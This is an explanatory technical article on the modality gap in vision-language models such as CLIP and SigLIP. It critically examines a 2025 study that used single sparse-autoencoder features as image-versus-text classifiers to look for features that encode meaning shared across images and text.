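# Using features as image-versus-text classifiers to test whether they encode meaning independent of modality

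## Shared embedding spaces and the question the test asks

Vision-language models are neural networks that take in both images and text. Many of them turn each input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. They place image and text embeddings in a joint embedding space, so that a computer can measure how well a picture and a caption fit each other. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, break this space into features, which are learned directions that each ideally stand for one recognisable thing, such as a colour or a kind of animal. Some features may encode a meaning that pictures and sentences share, while others may encode little more than the modality, that is, whether the input was an image or a text.

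One way to test whether a feature encodes modality or shared meaning is to use its direction as a classifier. If an input's position along that direction predicts whether the input is an image or text, researchers take the feature to encode modality. If not, the feature is a candidate for shared meaning. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) ran this test on the features of four models in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*.

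### Two encoders, one space

The best-known model of this type is CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how it was trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. CLIP is a dual encoder, which means that one network processes images and a separate network processes text. A learned matrix at the end of each network maps its output into the joint space, and CLIP then scales every embedding to length 1.

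Training works on batches of N matched pairs, with N = 32,768 in CLIP's case. The program compares every image in the batch with every text, producing an N × N table of similarities with the true pairs on the diagonal and more than a billion false pairs elsewhere. It then adjusts both encoders so that true pairs score higher and false pairs lower. This amounts to picking the right text for each image from the 32,768 in the batch, and the right image for each text. As *Generative Models* (2026) points out, the only supervision is which image and text belong together. A caption only has to lie nearer to its image than the competing captions do, so the two need not land on the same point. In practice, image embeddings and text embeddings occupy separate regions, a separation called the modality gap.

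The similarity in the table comes from a dot product, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. For vectors of length 1, this equals the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal (at right angles). A direction is a vector of length 1, and the dot product of an embedding with it is the embedding's projection, a single number that measures how far the embedding extends in that direction. For example, the vector (1, 0) has a projection of 0.6 on the direction (0.6, 0.8), while (0.8, −0.6) is orthogonal to that direction and has a projection of 0. Any part of an embedding that is orthogonal to the direction doesn't affect the projection, so one projection discards nearly all the information in the embedding.

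CLIP itself classifies images by projection. A user embeds the name or description of each class as text, projects the image embedding onto each text embedding, and picks the class with the largest projection.

### Features as directions

The idea that a direction can encode a meaning is older than CLIP. In 2013, researchers noticed that in word embeddings "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. The general idea is now called the linear representation hypothesis, and *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates three claims that often share that name. The first is that pairs differing only in the concept all differ within one shared subspace. The second is that a linear probe, a classifier that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of the coordinates, can read the concept from the embedding.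 The third is that adding a vector to the embedding can change the concept. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also argues that such formulations place a feature in different mathematical objects, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. Using a feature to classify modality provides evidence only about what a probe can read.

Even there, the choice of labels matters. Lee and colleagues recount experiments on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes on the same network trained to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%. The network did encode the board, and the first probes scored poorly because the experimenters had picked the wrong labels. The survey concludes that a claim about linear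 representation is definite only when it specifies the model, the location in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Papadimitriou and colleagues got their features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that rewrite each embedding as a weighted sum of a few learned directions. They passed COCO, a dataset of photographs with captions, through each model and stacked 600,000 embeddings into a matrix A, one per row. Three of the models, CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, are encoder models like the one above. AIMv2 is autoregressive, producing its output piece by piece.

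The SAE begins with a matrix of encoder weights W, which has one column per feature. The dot product of an embedding with a column, plus a constant from the vector b, gives that feature a score for that embedding. A selection rule, written Π, then keeps the largest scores and sets all others to zero. What remains is the sparse code:

Z = Π(AW + b)

Each entry of Z is an activation, the weight of one feature for one input, and most entries are zero. The decoder matrix D has one row per feature, and that row is the feature's direction in embedding space. Adding up the rows of the active features, each multiplied by its activation, gives back an approximation of the embedding:

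A ≈ ZD

Training adjusts W, b and D, without using labels, to make the squared difference between A and ZD small. A person gives a feature a name such as "dog" only after training, by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

The selection rule has several versions. TopK keeps the k largest scores for each input. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used it on the language model GPT-4 with up to 16 million features. BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the n × k largest scores across a batch of n inputs, so a complicated input can use more features than a simple one. On language-model data, the number of active features per input ranged from one to more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces selection across the batch. Papadimitriou and colleagues chose BatchTopK because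 it gave slightly better reconstructions than the alternatives at the same sparsity.

A feature therefore has two vectors, a column of W that detects it and a row of D that writes it back, and the two can differ. The original *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2013) used one set of weights for both jobs, so they were the same. Gao and colleagues initialize them to be equal and let them diverge during training. An example with invented numbers shows why they diverge. Suppose two features have decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). An embedding that contains only the second feature still has a projection of 0.8 on the first feature's direction, so detecting the first feature with that direction would give a false positive. The encoder can avoid this by using (1, −4/3) instead, whose dot product is 1 with the first direction and 0 with the second. The cosine between this vector and the first feature's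 decoder direction is only 0.6.

Real SAEs follow this pattern. In SAEs trained on text embeddings, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that the more closely a feature resembled some other feature, the less similar its encoder and decoder vectors were. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured an average cosine between the two vectors of about 0.8 in SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-9B, and about 0.55 in its early layers. The values for Llama-3.1-8B were well below those for Gemma. This mismatch matters for the modality test because the features that Papadimitriou and colleagues project onto are the rows of D, but the columns of W determine when a feature activates.

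### Which inputs use a feature

Researchers use "energy" for two different measures of how strongly a feature activates across a dataset. Papadimitriou and colleagues define it as the feature's average activation. By this measure, energy is concentrated in a few features. In SAEs with 4,096 features on SigLIP2, the top 512 held about 99% of the total. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, define energy as the average squared activation, which gives more weight to rare, strong activations. For example, a feature that fires at strength 1 on 1% of inputs and one that fires at strength 0.1 on 10% both have an average activation of 0.01, but their average squared activations are 0.01 and 0.001.

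The modality score gives the share of a feature's average activation that comes from images:

modality score of feature i = E_image(z_i) / (E_image(z_i) + E_text(z_i))

Here z_i is the activation of feature i, and E_image and E_text are its averages over image and text inputs. A feature that averages 0.03 on images and 0.01 on text scores 0.75. The score ranges from 0 for a feature that activates only on text to 1 for a feature that activates only on images.

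*Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) defines a closely related measure, the Modality Dominance Score, on CLIP's own coordinates instead of SAE features. It computes the image share within each matched pair and then averages the shares, whereas the modality score averages the strengths first, and this can change the result. If a feature has strengths of 0.9 (image) and 0.1 (text) on one pair and 0.01 and 0.09 on another, the average of the two shares is 0.5, while the modality score is 0.83.

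Papadimitriou and colleagues found that, on all four models, most of the energy belonged to features with modality scores near 0 or 1, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to find concepts shared between images and text. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) reports the same split for standard SAEs on the same models.

### What a "dog" feature might be

Suppose a feature activates strongly for photographs of dogs. It may stand for dogs in any form, for dogs as they look in photographs, or merely for photographs, with dogs prominent among the examples that somebody happened to inspect. Idealised, the three readings predict the following strengths:

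| What the feature stands for | Photo of a dog | Photo of a bus | Sentence about a dog | Sentence about a bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | high | low | high | low |
| Dog in a photograph | high | low | low | low |
| Photograph | high | high | low | low |

The modality score separates the top row from the other two but cannot separate those two from each other, since both give 1. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore turned from activations to geometry. If a feature is really about being a photograph, they reasoned, its direction should run from the text region towards the image region. Their test of this goes as follows:

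1. Take a collection of image embeddings and text embeddings, ideally in equal numbers.
2. Project each embedding a onto the feature's direction d, which gives one number, p = a · d.
3. Pick a threshold t, and label everything on one side of it "image" and everything on the other side "text".
4. Count the share of correct labels.

With equal numbers of both, and images on the high side, the result is

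modality accuracy = ½ × (share of images with p > t) + ½ × (share of texts with p ≤ t)

and guessing gives 0.5. The SAE's selection rule plays no part in it. An ordinary linear probe would be free to search for whichever direction separates the classes best; here the SAE has already fixed the direction, and only the threshold and the choice of side remain open. Gao and colleagues had earlier used single features as classifiers in a similar way, on 61 yes-or-no tasks such as sentiment and language identification, though they fed the classifier the encoder's score and not the projection on the decoder direction. They were also after something else: whether any feature had captured a known concept, where the modality test starts from a feature and tries to find out what it has captured.

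In a post for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Papadimitriou and colleagues interpret an accuracy of 1 as meaning that the feature lines up with the directions that define modality. They interpret an accuracy of 0.5 as meaning that the feature is orthogonal to those directions and "therefore likely encodes some aspect of meaning independent from modality". The inference from orthogonality to meaning needs examining. In the table, the top row should score near 0.5 and the bottom row near 1, but it is unclear where "dog in a photograph" belongs, since most photographs contain no dog.

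### Use, direction and meaning

The modality score summarises which inputs activate a feature, as recorded in the code Z. Modality accuracy measures how well the feature's direction in D separates image embeddings from text embeddings. The two can disagree because the encoder weights and the selection rule determine which embeddings activate a feature. Papadimitriou and colleagues report many features that activate almost exclusively for one modality but classify modality badly.

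The inputs that activate a feature are an unreliable guide to what it means. Gao and colleagues cite a language-model feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated grader gave the explanation "fires on the word stop" a high score, although it was far too broad. Liu and Deng object more generally that a list of activating contexts cannot show what changes in the model's computation when the feature is switched off.

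Dhimoïla and colleagues distinguish when a feature activates from what information it carries. A feature is unimodal if it activates for only one modality and bimodal if it activates for both. Its information is modality-specific if it concerns something peculiar to one modality, such as the cropping of an image, and cross-modal if it helps match images with texts. A bimodal feature could still fail to be cross-modal. For example, a feature that fired equally for pictures of dogs and sentences about buses would have a modality score of 0.5. Neither the modality score nor the modality accuracy would reveal this failure, because both ignore which text belongs to which image. Shuffling the captions among the photographs in the dataset would change neither number.

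## Classifying whole embeddings as image or text

Statisticians used classifiers to compare samples long before anyone applied them to vision-language models. They reasoned that if no classifier can tell two samples apart, the samples come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes a procedure that labels one sample 0 and the other 1, trains a classifier on part of the data, and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the distributions are identical, accuracy on n held-out items stays close to 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), which is 0.005 for 10,000 items. Accuracy well above 0.5 means the distributions differ. Accuracy near 0.5 is weaker evidence that they are the same, because a simple classifier can miss nonlinear differences that a more flexible one would find. Researchers in domain adaptation, who try to make a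 model trained on one kind of data work on another, use the same logic in training. They train a classifier to tell the two kinds of data apart and an encoder to defeat it. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) mentions that other researchers used a modality classifier in this way to bring text and audio embeddings closer together.

### The gap in CLIP

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*. To measure it in CLIP, they embedded 5,000 photographs and captions from COCO and found a distance of 0.82 between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. Every CLIP embedding has length 1, so this distance can't exceed 2. They saw the same separation in models for videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

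They then tested whether CLIP's training loss, which training minimises, is lower with the gap than without it. They shifted the image and text embeddings towards each other, rescaled each embedding to length 1, and recalculated the loss at each distance. The loss was lowest at 0.82, the distance at the end of training, and rose as the two sets of embeddings moved closer together. This result depended on the temperature, a number that divides the similarities before the loss is calculated. CLIP's temperature was 0.01 at the end of training, which makes small differences in similarity affect the loss strongly. At higher temperatures, the minimum at 0.82 gradually disappeared, and closing the gap lowered the loss. However, Liang and colleagues calculated the loss on batches of 50 pairs, whereas CLIP trained on batches of 32,768.

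Part of the gap exists before training starts. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone of the embedding space, and two networks with different random weights produce different cones, even from the same data. Liang and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on COCO in two ways. With ordinary random weights, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. When they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, it grew from 0.04 to 0.75. They concluded that the starting weights and the loss both contribute to the gap.

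### Perfect separation under ideal conditions

The distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding doesn't show whether the two sets overlap. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, therefore also trained a linear classifier on 80% of the embeddings to label each one as image or text, and tested it on the remaining 20%. They call its test accuracy linear separability.

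Their main experiment removed everything that researchers had blamed for the gap:

- They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, so there was only one modality.
- They shifted the second encoder's embeddings onto the first encoder's before training, so there was no gap at the start.
- Each matched pair consisted of two copies of the same image, so there were no mismatched pairs.

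They trained this model on 2,048 COCO images for 1,200 passes through the data, until the loss reached zero. Separability rose from 0.50 to 1.00, but the distance between the averages rose only from 0.00 to 0.06.

A classifier can separate two groups of embeddings perfectly even when their averages are close, provided each group is thin enough in the direction that separates them. Two groups whose centres are 0.06 apart don't overlap if each is less than 0.06 thick in that direction. The classifier separated the embeddings perfectly even though both inputs were images, so it had learned which encoder produced an embedding. In an ordinary dual encoder, each modality always has its own encoder, so a modality classifier can't distinguish traces of the input being a photograph from traces of the image encoder.

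Bahrudeen and Abdul Rahim (2024), in *Topological Perspectives on Optimal Multimodal Embedding Spaces*, report a similar result for a model that matches stories with critiques of them. Although both are text, a linear classifier distinguished them with 98.9% accuracy. For image and text embeddings from a version of CLIP, they report accuracies of 99.9% on LAION, the web collection that the model had trained on, and 100% on COCO. For CLOOB, a model with a different loss, the accuracies were 75.2% on LAION and 99.6% on COCO. Accuracy therefore depends on both the model and the dataset, and a model that mixes the modalities on familiar data may separate them almost completely on other data.

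However, image and text embeddings usually separate almost perfectly, and not only in dual encoders. Papadimitriou and colleagues found separate image and text cones in all four of their models, including AIMv2. *Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines generative models, in which image and text tokens enter a language model together. A linear probe separated the two kinds of token perfectly before the language model had processed them.

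### Why the gap arises

Later papers explain the gap by something other than Liang and colleagues' starting cones. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, attributed it to information imbalance: a caption mentions only part of what a picture contains, so the image encoder can't determine which part to encode. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, proved under idealised assumptions that minimising the loss closes the gap even if the embeddings stay in cones, but not if image and text embeddings collapse into different subspaces. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, dispute this, since their simulations produced a gap without this collapse. In their account, the image and text clouds begin tight and far apart. Training first flattens each cloud along the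 line between them, then aligns matched pairs in all other directions, leaving a constant offset. This flattening would explain how Fahim and colleagues' clouds could be 0.06 apart and still not overlap.

Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, gave two image encoders identical starting weights and trained them on altered copies of the same handwritten digits. A gap appeared at low temperatures but not at high ones. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (2025) contains a theorem that also links the gap to the contrastive loss. If every matched pair has a positive dot product and every mismatched pair a negative one, some flat boundary through the origin separates the images from the texts, with at most as many texts on the wrong side as the space has dimensions. With ten billion pairs and a thousand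 dimensions, that is at most one text in ten million. The work of 2025 and 2026 suggests that the gap comes from the contrastive loss and the way it trains two separate encoders, rather than from any inherent difference between pictures and words. Researchers still dispute the role of dimension collapse.

Mager and colleagues also show that the classifier can be reduced to chance. When they fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with its usual low temperature, modality accuracy was 99.98%. When they raised the temperature to 0.70 during training, it fell to 50.12%, and linear probes recognised the objects in COCO's images and captions much better. But accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs without further training fell from 51.9% to 15.5%, and the share of images for which the model ranked the right caption first fell from about 76% to 50%. Chance accuracy on whole embeddings therefore does not guarantee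 that the space is good at matching images with text.

### The direction that separates the averages

A trained classifier can combine all the coordinates, so we can't infer from its accuracy how many directions it needs to separate images from text. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, measured how much of the separation lies along a single direction. They tested 23 combinations of encoder and dataset, using three CLIP encoders, two SigLIP encoders and several image and caption datasets. For each of five random seeds, they estimated every direction on half of the data and measured its effect on the other half.

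For each combination, they pooled the image and text embeddings and calculated the principal components without using the image and text labels. The first principal component is the direction along which the pooled embeddings vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it. The first component accounted for 94.4–99.9% of the squared distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding.

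That percentage measures how closely the first principal component matches the modality direction, which is the difference between the two averages. It isn't evidence that this difference lies along one direction, because the difference between any two averages is a single vector and always does. Sharma and Saxena found that the first principal component and the modality direction almost coincide. The cosine between them was at least 0.9718, which squared gives 0.944, the bottom of their range. So the largest source of variation in these embeddings is which encoder they came from, ahead of anything about their content.

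They scored each direction by its AUC (area under the curve). Here this is the probability that a randomly chosen image has a larger projection on the direction than a randomly chosen text. An AUC of 1 means that every image lies above every text, so that some threshold classifies them all correctly. An AUC of 0.5 means that neither modality tends to lie higher, and 0 means that every text lies above every image. Unlike accuracy, the AUC doesn't require anyone to choose a threshold. The results were:

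| Direction | Modality AUC |
|---|---|
| First principal component | 1.0 |
| Second principal component | 0.437–0.781, depending on the combination |
| 460 random directions | 0.500 on average |

The last row, for random directions, is less informative than it looks. Reversing a direction turns an AUC of 0.7 into 0.3, and a random direction is equally likely to point either way. If AUCs below 0.5 were left unflipped, as the value of 0.437 suggests, random directions would average 0.5 even if many of them separated the modalities fairly well. The second component is a better comparison, and its AUC of 0.781 shows that it still carries a good deal of information about modality, though far less than the first.

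### Removing that direction

Sharma and Saxena next removed the first component and measured the effect on three tasks. In classification, the model compares an image with a list of class descriptions. In standard retrieval, an image query ranks only texts, or a text query ranks only images. In mixed retrieval, images and texts compete in one list, and the correct answer is the query's partner from the other modality. They compared four operations that other researchers had often treated as equivalent:

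| Operation | Classification accuracy | Standard retrieval (mean recall) | Mixed retrieval (NDCG@10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract each modality's average position along the direction | −2.06 points | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete each embedding's whole projection on the direction | −2.13 points | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete the projection, then rescale to length 1 | −9.14 points | −0.143 | +0.122 |
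| Subtract each modality's entire average embedding | +2.47 points | −0.014 | +0.169 |

Mean recall is the share of correct answers found among the top 1, 5 and 10 results, averaged over the three cut-offs. NDCG@10 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when correct answers appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

To see why one direction can have such different effects, split the similarity of an image x and a text t into two parts:

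x · t = (similarity in all other directions) + β_x β_t

where β_x and β_t are their projections on the first component. If all texts had the same β_t, removing the component would subtract the same amount from every class description, and the image would get the same label as before. But when Sharma and Saxena subtracted the average image position from each image, 27% of the predictions changed. Of all the images, 7.8% went from right to wrong and 5.8% from wrong to right. Class descriptions must therefore differ from one another along the very direction that separates images from text, and on balance the difference was slightly useful.

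This matters for the feature test because a direction can classify modality perfectly and still carry information about content. The texts can all lie below the threshold while their exact positions depend on what they are about. High modality accuracy therefore shows that a direction carries modality, but not that it carries only modality. In the idealised account of Chowers and colleagues, each modality has a constant position along the gap, so that position carries no information about content. Sharma and Saxena's encoders evidently don't fit this ideal. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) also reports that shifting the averages steadily closer together eventually lowers accuracy on ten classification datasets.

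Much of the damage in the third row of the table comes from rescaling. Deleting the projection leaves some embeddings shorter than others, and rescaling them all to length 1 distorts the ranking by erasing those differences. In standard retrieval, this lowered mean recall from 0.851 to 0.707, and a correction based on the embeddings' geometry raised it back to 0.844.

Deleting the projection onto the first component improved mixed retrieval because that component had been sorting the list by modality. In a larger set of 48 mixed-retrieval comparisons, NDCG@10 was 0.0002 with unchanged embeddings. The correct answer almost never reached the top ten because candidates from the query's own modality filled the list. Deleting the projection raised the score to 0.216. Deleting the second component raised it only to 0.0013, and deleting random directions made no difference.

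Sharma and Saxena found that these effects only partly carried over to a held-out encoder, a CLIP model with a different architecture. They correctly predicted whether an operation would help or harm in 10 of 12 cases, but only one of their seven numerical predictions fell within the range they had specified.

### More than a difference in averages

The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that modality occupies one direction and is absent from all the others.

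The first component doesn't contain the whole difference between the image and text averages. After Sharma and Saxena deleted it, the two averages were still about 0.058 apart on average, close to the 0.06 at which Fahim and colleagues had measured perfect separation. Whether 0.058 is enough to separate these embeddings depends on how much the embeddings within each modality vary along the remaining difference. Modality seems to have remained easy to detect, since a measure of how strongly mixed retrieval rankings were sorted by modality fell only from 0.9999 to 0.795.

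Two distributions can also have the same average and still differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the texts' projections along some direction lie between −1 and 1 and average 0, while half the images lie at −2 and half at 2. Both averages are 0 and the AUC is 0.5, but the rule "call it an image if it is further than 1.5 from zero" classifies every embedding correctly. No single threshold on the projection can do as well. More generally, no linear classifier can be perfect when the averages coincide, because if every image lay above the threshold and every text below it, the average image would lie above the average text.

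Real embeddings have differences of this kind. Schrodi and colleagues could separate images from texts perfectly using only two of CLIP's own coordinates, which varied a lot within one modality and hardly at all within the other. Sharma and Saxena subtracted each modality's average, which removes the difference in averages in every direction, but the image and text distributions still differed in 21 of the 23 combinations. When Dhimoïla and colleagues compare ways of closing the gap, they allow for this by scoring each one on both the distance between the averages and the accuracy of a linear probe.

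The modalities can even differ in how they arrange the same concepts. Schrodi and colleagues computed the average embedding of each class in a dataset, once from images and once from text. For each class, they ranked the other classes by closeness in each modality and compared the two rankings. Their measure is 0 for identical rankings, 1 for reversed ones, and about 0.5 for unrelated ones. It was close to 0.5 for both CLIP and SigLIP on CIFAR-100 and three subsets of ImageNet. Shifting all the image embeddings to overlap the text embeddings would not correct this mismatch.

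### Which features carry modality

A classifier that succeeds on whole embeddings shows that they contain information about modality, but not which features hold it, because a linear classifier can add up many weak signals. Suppose that an embedding has 1,000 independent, normally distributed coordinates, each with the same standard deviation for images and texts, and that the image average is 0.2 standard deviations above the text average in each one. A threshold halfway between the averages then classifies 54% of embeddings correctly from any single coordinate. Summing all 1,000 coordinates multiplies the difference between the averages by 1,000 but the standard deviation by only √1,000, or about 32. The averages of the sum are therefore 6.3 standard deviations apart, and a threshold halfway between them classifies 99.9% of embeddings correctly.

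A classifier would reach the same 99.9% if one coordinate carried the whole difference and the other 999 carried none. The difference in averages lies along one direction in both cases, so that finding can't distinguish them. If the signal is spread out, that direction weights all 1,000 coordinates equally; if it is concentrated, the direction is the single coordinate. Classifying with one feature at a time, as Papadimitriou and colleagues did, would give 54% for every coordinate if the signal were spread out, but 99.9% for one coordinate and 50% for the rest if it were concentrated.

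## The 2025 experiment that used each feature as a classifier

Papadimitriou and colleagues used one SAE feature at a time to classify inputs as images or text. They first presented the work in April 2025 and published it at that year's Conference on Language Modeling. Some features separated images from text almost perfectly, and many others did little better than guessing. The researchers concluded that many features encode meaning common to both modalities even though they activate for only one. How well the results support this conclusion depends on which features scored near 0.5, and on some details of the test that the researchers didn't report.

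### Training the autoencoders

The experiment used a separate SAE for each of the four models, trained on that model's 600,000 COCO embeddings, scaled to length 1. The vision-language models stayed unchanged. Each SAE had 4,096 features and trained for 30 passes over the data, or about 18 million examples, though the reconstruction error levelled off after roughly ten passes. Activations could not be negative, and the sparsity setting allowed five active features per embedding, or about 0.1% of the total. BatchTopK guarantees five only as an average across a batch, although the training details describe it as the exact number for every input.

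To check that SAEs suited these embeddings, they compared five methods of finding features on all four models. They measured how many features each method used per embedding and how well it reconstructed the embeddings, using the following score:

R² = 1 − (squared reconstruction error) / (squared distance of the embeddings from their overall average)

R² is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 when every embedding is replaced with the overall average. TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs achieved the best trade-offs. JumpReLU sets every score below a learned threshold to zero. However, a high R² is only weak evidence that the features encode content. Sharma and Saxena found that pooled image and text embeddings vary most along the direction that separates the modalities, so an SAE can raise its R² considerably just by reproducing each embedding's modality.

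### Which features come back after retraining

If a feature appears in one training run and not in the next, it may be an accident of the random starting weights. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore trained SAEs with five different random seeds and compared the resulting features. The numbering of features is arbitrary, so they first had to work out which feature in one run corresponded to which feature in another. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Stability is the average cosine under that pairing:

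stability = the largest possible value of (1/c) × Σ cos(d_i, d′_i)

Here c is the number of features, d_i is a feature direction from one run, and d′_i is the direction paired with it from the other run. Two runs with the same directions would score 1.

Stability was 0.16 across all 4,096 features, but 0.92 for the 512 features with the most energy in each run. A cosine of 0.92 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees, so the highest-energy features were similar across runs.

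We can work out from these two figures how poorly the other 3,584 features matched. One possible pairing of all 4,096 features pairs the top 512 with each other and the rest with each other. The best pairing overall is at least as good as that one, so the average cosine for the rest can be at most

(0.16 × 4,096 − 0.92 × 512) / 3,584 ≈ 0.05

Directions with a cosine of 0.05 are almost at right angles, so a typical rare feature had no counterpart in the next run.

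Part of the reason may be that few inputs use these features. With five active features per embedding, 600,000 embeddings produce three million activations. If all activations were equally strong, the top 512 features, which hold 99% of the energy, would average about 5,800 activations each per pass through the data, and the others about eight each. The rare features could activate more often than this, since their activations may be weaker than average, but the SAE still has few examples to learn them from.

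Rare features can be meaningful. The researchers built a browsing tool called VLM-Explore, which displays the inputs that activate each feature most, and found low-energy features for yaks and for Valentine's Day hearts. High-energy features tended to be broader, such as "red" or "two women". They concluded that SAEs are reliable tools for interpreting these embeddings only if one takes energy into account.

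They also varied the training data, using seven mixtures that ranged from five images per text to five texts per image. More text produced more text features, and more images produced more image features, but the high-energy features and their patterns of activation stayed much the same. This makes it unlikely that the high-energy features favour one modality merely because the training data contained more of it. The evidence is less exact than for the random seeds, because readers have to judge by eye whether the large points on one map resemble those on another. The maps were made with UMAP, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions and keeps neighbours together as far as possible.

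### Modality scores and modality accuracies disagree

When each feature counts once, the modality scores cluster at 0 and 1, with a smaller group around 0.5. The group around 0.5 almost disappears when features are weighted by energy. The SAEs therefore reconstruct images almost entirely with image features, and text with text features.

The accuracies are much less one-sided. Papadimitriou and colleagues present them as histograms and describe the results in words, without giving the share of features in any range:

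| | Modality score | Modality accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature counts once | Peaks at 0 and 1, some features around 0.5 | Many features highly accurate, a substantial number near 0.5 |
| Features weighted by energy | Almost everything near 0 or 1 | Features at 1 have very high energy, but less accurate ones still have a significant amount |

The energy-weighted accuracy histogram is on the left according to the caption, but on the right according to the main text. This discrepancy doesn't affect the general finding, because both describe the best modality classifiers as mostly high-energy features.

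The near-chance group was more noticeable in CLIP and AIMv2 than in SigLIP and SigLIP2. This difference doesn't match the models' architectures, since CLIP is a dual encoder like the two SigLIP models, while AIMv2 is autoregressive. The researchers don't explain the difference.

The researchers call it an apparent contradiction that many features scored near 0.5 but activated for only one modality. They attribute this to the SAE's selection rule, which can pick a feature for only one modality even when image and text projections overlap heavily. A year later, Dhimoïla and colleagues, including one of the 2025 researchers, still found the split by modality "puzzling" and trained a different kind of SAE to look for shared features.

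The features with accuracies near 0.5 are mostly low-energy ones, which failed to reappear after retraining. In an SAE with 4,096 features, seven out of every eight lie outside the top 512 by energy, so a histogram that counts each feature once mostly shows features that another random seed would have replaced.

The energy-weighted histogram is the better evidence by the researchers' own standard. It gives their conclusion some support, since features that classify modality imperfectly still hold a significant amount of the energy. But their phrase "less aligned with modality" could describe a feature with an accuracy of 0.8 as well as one with 0.5, and only the second would be a candidate for shared meaning under their test. Each run might also find different rare features but roughly the same proportion near chance, in which case the histogram would be stable even though the features in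 it were not. The stability figures compare directions, so they can't show whether this happens.

### Reading an accuracy of 0.5 or 1

The researchers took an accuracy of 0.5 to mean that a feature is orthogonal "to every linear direction that defines modality" and an accuracy of 1 to mean that it is aligned with such a direction. They inferred these angles from the accuracies without measuring them. Their evidence for separate image and text cones comes from average angles between pairs of embeddings, which don't provide a modality direction to compare each feature with. Accuracy also depends on how widely the embeddings spread along a feature's direction, so it doesn't translate directly into an angle.

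Orthogonality does not by itself establish shared meaning, and the researchers infer one from the other with varying confidence. In the main text of the paper, they write that a near-chance feature "may encode cross-modal structure". In the caption, they write that it "likely" encodes meaning independent of modality. In their post for the Kempner Institute, Papadimitriou and colleagues describe many nearly orthogonal features as "encoding cross-modal concepts", without qualification. Only the first wording fits the evidence, because the test does not check whether images and texts with the same content have similar projections on the feature.

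The researchers' own examples suggest that a feature could score near chance without encoding any shared meaning. One SigLIP feature activates for captions that express uncertainty or use verbs such as "would" and "should", including a caption which speculates that a man chose his dog because their hair matches. The researchers describe it as an abstract feature of language and found no clear visual connection between the captions. Most captions contain no such speculation, so there is no obvious reason for the feature to separate captions in general from photographs. If its accuracy is near 0.5, it would pass the test as a candidate for cross-modal meaning even though it seems to be specific to language.

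A CLIP feature raises the same problem for images. It activates for outdoor photographs with rounded edges and the colours of old film, and the researchers could find no higher-level meaning that connects them. Most photographs in COCO don't look like that, so this feature might also classify modality badly. The paper doesn't give the accuracy of either feature, so it's unclear whether they are real counterexamples.

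High accuracies are also hard to interpret. Features with an accuracy of 1 are generally high in energy, and high-energy features are typically ones like "red" and "two women". Unless all the features like these have lower accuracies, some features with obvious content classify modality almost perfectly, even though the researchers expect features that follow the modality cones to have little cross-modal content.

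### Details that could change the accuracies

The description of the test is short, and anyone repeating the experiment would have to make several choices that the paper doesn't specify.

The threshold matters most. Suppose images have projections between 0.25 and 0.35 on some feature, and texts between 0.10 and 0.20. A threshold of 0.22 classifies every embedding correctly. A threshold of zero classifies every embedding as an image, so the accuracy is 0.5 if there are equal numbers of each. The same feature would then count as a perfect modality classifier with the first threshold and as a candidate for shared meaning with the second. In their post, Papadimitriou and colleagues describe a feature aligned with modality as giving "100% separability", which suggests that they fitted the threshold to the data, but they don't describe how.

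The balance between images and texts also affects what accuracy counts as chance. COCO has about five captions per photograph, so with every photograph and caption included, a classifier that always answered "text" would be right about 83% of the time. The researchers treat 0.5 as chance, so they presumably used equal numbers of images and texts or an accuracy that gives both classes equal weight.

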